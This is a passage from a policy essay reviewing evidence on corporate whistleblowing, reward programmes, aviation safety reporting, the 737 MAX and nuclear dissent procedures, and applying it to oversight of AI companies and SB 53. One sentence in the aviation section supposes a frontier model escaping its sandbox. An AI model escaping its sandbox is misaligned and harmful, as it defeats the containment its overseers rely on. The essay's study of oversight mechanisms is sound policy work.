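Some frauds get past internal channels and become public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) used about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 7%.

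Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' share partly to the fact that staff come across evidence in their work, while an outside lawyer or regulator has to search for it. But people other than employees exposed about five in six of the frauds, often using published accounts or a legal right to inspect. Few outsiders have either for a model that is still in a laboratory, so exposing problems depends more on insiders in AI than in finance.

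Employees stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases they exposed. Among those who were named, 82% alleged that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The sample leaves out anyone whose manager listened and fixed the problem quietly, but the figure is still discouraging for someone deciding whether to go public.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also banned retaliation against staff who reported fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect. But the auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when a new standard made auditors more responsible for finding fraud. The period after the change was short, and the scandals would probably have frightened auditors even without the new standard, but the comparison suggests that requiring someone to look for fraud can achieve more than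 protecting people who happen to see it. This supports the proposals for independent AI audits and should lower expectations of what a whistleblower law can do alone.

It is harder to establish whether employees are safer reporting inside a company or outside it. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues examined 102 retaliation cases from 2010 to 2018. In 91% of them the employee had reported only internally, and in 5% only to the government. Kohn and colleagues, who include a partner at a whistleblower law firm, conclude that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation.

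Internal reporters' large share of retaliation cases doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting to the government. If 1,000 people report only to their company and 50 only to the government, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation, internal reporters make up 100 of the 105 cases, or about 95%, even though both groups ran the same risk. The study does establish that internal reporting is far from safe, and that a law that doesn't cover it leaves out most of the people who end up in court.

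### Paying people to go to the government

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards whistleblowers as well as protecting them. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Many people feared that staff would skip their company's own channels to claim a reward.

The best-known evidence against this comes from the SEC (2021). About 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders. Before going to the SEC, more than 75% of those insiders had raised the problem internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew of it. The AIWI campaign post overstated this finding when it said that three-quarters of all award winners had reported internally first. Three-quarters of the insiders is only about 45% of all recipients, and some of those had told nobody at the company.

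Award winners are also a small, successful minority of the people who send tips, and the SEC may pay more to those who used internal channels. Newer figures are not available. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that the SEC had dropped this statistic from its 2022 report without explanation, along with five other kinds of information. The SEC's 2025 report does not include it either. Still, if rewards had stopped people from using internal channels, the 2021 figure should have been much lower.

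Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked American adults to imagine that their employer was selling cars that illegally polluted. Reporting internally might stop the pollution and so cost them a government reward. Among people who generally cared about others' welfare, 61.1% said they would always report internally anyway, as did 45.5% of those who mainly considered their own. Of the participants who would not have reported to the authorities without a reward, 73% said they would for $200,000. Answers about hypothetical rewards are weak evidence, but Iwasaki notes that research on this question is scarce.

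Large rewards may discourage internal reporting. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which an employee may prevent a crime by reporting it internally. Preventing it spares her the distress of working at a company that commits the crime, but she forfeits the reward. With a modest reward, many employees still prefer to prevent the crime. Above a certain amount, most do not report internally, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018). McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng, who similarly concluded that oversized payouts can discourage internal communication and delay repairs.

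Dodd-Frank also seems to have prevented some fraud. Some states already paid for tips about fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested, so the new federal rewards affected those companies less. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) used them as a comparison group and found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, relative to that group. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* gives the sample size as more than 1,800 companies.

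Berger and Lee measured fraud with a score that estimates the probability of manipulation from a company's accounts, rather than by counting proven cases. They suggest that managers who feared a tip to the SEC tightened internal controls to find problems first. If they are right, an outside threat made companies better at policing themselves, which is the most important idea in this research for AI. However, they measured the fall in the score, not what managers did to cause it.

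The SEC's reward would be hard to transfer to AI companies. A single fine under SB 53 is at most $1 million, which falls just short of the SEC's threshold for a reward. A reward of 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000, much less than the $1.6 million in shares that the dismissed researcher in an earlier example stood to lose.

Fraud is also easier to prove because it breaks a known law and leaves invoices, emails and bank records that an investigator can compare. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* argues that rewards work only where courts are accurate enough and false reports carry real penalties. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the twelve missing test runs reveal a danger. No court could confidently say which was right, so a penalty for being wrong would mostly scare careful people away from reporting.

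Reward programs can also draw a large volume of tips. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 48 people. A state office with one or two people able to read a model's logs could not sort through anywhere near that many. Rewards for AI staff would work best for conduct that resembles fraud, such as skipping a promised test or lying to the state about its result.

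### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation safety reporting covers errors and near misses, many of which break no law or break one by accident. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United learned of this through its internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

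The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976 NASA has run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
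3. They return the strip as proof of the report and remove identifying details from the account.
4. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and may add the anonymised account to a public database.

A reporter who files within ten days also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if she had not broken FAA rules in the previous five years.

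An AI version would suit an engineer who had set up a test environment badly, or the colleague who left out twelve runs in good faith. It would also spread warnings between companies, which no internal hotline can do. But the FAA's offer works because the FAA has a punishment it can waive. AI engineers hold no licences and fear punishment from their employers, so the law would have to bind the employers instead. Anonymity would also be harder to protect. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report that a frontier model had escaped its sandbox last week could come from only a handful of companies.

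The system is also poorly suited to complaints about a boss's decisions. NASA can tell the FAA that pilots keep misreading a chart, but it cannot require anyone to redraw the chart.

### Why warnings about the 737 MAX failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. An investigation published in September 2020 by the US House transportation committee found that people inside Boeing had seen parts of the problem years before the crashes.

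In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design and did not tell the FAA about the pilot's slow response. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. His warning was about the quality of the work rather than MCAS, but Boeing was in a hurry and resisted it too.

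The FAA, Boeing's regulator, could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA's information about the aircraft therefore came largely from people whose careers depended on the manufacturer. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

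Better information did not prevent the second crash either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had reminded pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a binding rule solves the problem. AI regulators would face the same temptation to borrow the companies' experts, and with better reason, because few others understand the models. A defender of regulation can reply that the FAA eventually grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, after other countries had grounded it. However, no American agency clearly has that power over an AI model.

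### Dissent in nuclear power

The nuclear industry's rules on dissent are at least as relevant to AI as the backups and slow planning that Robinson admired in nuclear plants. Since 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has expected operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff can raise concerns with their employer or the NRC without fear of retaliation.

The expectation is only a policy statement, but binding rules support it. An operator that retaliates against someone for raising a safety concern can be fined or lose its licence. Another rule requires operators to promptly identify and correct problems that affect the quality of safety equipment, and to find the cause of serious ones and prevent them from recurring. NRC inspectors based at each plant can check the records. SB 53 requires an AI company to receive a warning and report back on it but,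 unlike the nuclear rule, does not require the company to fix the problem.

Even these rules failed for years at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer, noticed that the plant was moving all its hot fuel into a cooling pool during refuelling, which he believed broke its licence. He pressed his managers about it for years and petitioned the NRC in 1995. *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996 and reported that the NRC had long known of the practice.

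With all three reactors shut down, the NRC ordered the owner in October 1996 to bring in an independent outsider to oversee how the company handled employees' concerns. In 1997 it imposed a record fine of $2.1 million. One of the reactors never restarted. The NRC used its power to repair the company's internal channel only after an engineer and a magazine had embarrassed both the agency and the company.

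The NRC also lets its own staff dispute its decisions by filing a written "differing professional opinion." A manager appoints a panel of at least three people, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel examines the evidence and reports its findings. A senior official then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. Like many concerns about AI, his involved a rare event and divided qualified experts. The panel rejected his view, and in September 2014 the NRC rejected his appeal. He still worked for the agency, and the public could read both his argument and the response.

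An AI company could adopt this process without any new law. For the twelve missing runs, a panel that included someone the researcher trusted would have to review all 200 runs and explain its conclusion. Peck waited more than a year, but some outside tests of AI models last eight days, so the panel would need to work far faster. The company would also have to hold the release until the panel answered, and a company under pressure might not agree to that voluntarily.

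| Process | Who examines the concern | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting system | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | Analysis, and an alert if the hazard is urgent |
| Nuclear plant's own process | The operator, with NRC inspectors checking | Correction of the fault |
| NRC's process for its own staff | A panel with a member the dissenter proposed | A written decision and a chance to appeal |
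| SB 53's anonymous channel | The AI company | Monthly updates to the reporter |

Aviation and nuclear power wrote many of their rules after accidents. Aviation regulators can use millions of flights a year to estimate how often a part fails, and reactor designs stay in service for decades. AI regulators have a few incidents to learn from, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the models involved are out of date within months, so they can't copy a numerical limit from either industry with much confidence. A procedure for handling disagreement is easier to adopt, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance who is right.

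### Do internal channels and outside enforcement compete?

On balance, the research suggests that internal hotlines and legal protection make each other work better. Insiders mostly told their employers first, even when the government offered them money, and companies apparently improved their financial reporting when staff could take concerns elsewhere. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that companies with more heavily used internal systems had more reports to regulators, so encouraging staff to speak up does not seem to cause a surge in outside complaints.

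This evidence gives some support to voluntary safeguards. Most warnings will start inside the company whatever the law says, and a regulator that made internal reporting pointless would lose its best way to get problems fixed early. But the evidence also weakens the claim that internal channels are enough alone. Companies had hotlines before Dodd-Frank, and the likelihood of fraud still fell when outsiders began to pay for tips. At Millstone, the company fixed its internal channel only after an order from the regulator.

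None of these studies compares voluntary and enforced safeguards in cases where the dangerous conduct is legal and experts disagree about the danger, as they often do with AI. The case for combining the two kinds of safeguard in such situations rests on analogy. The 737 MAX shows how the combination can fail when the regulator relies on the company for information.

A badly drafted law can also discourage internal reporting. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells her manager first, as most insiders do, has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley protections if the company fires her before she contacts the SEC. A careful lawyer would therefore tell her to report to the SEC before telling her manager. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting covered employees whether they report internally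 or to the government.
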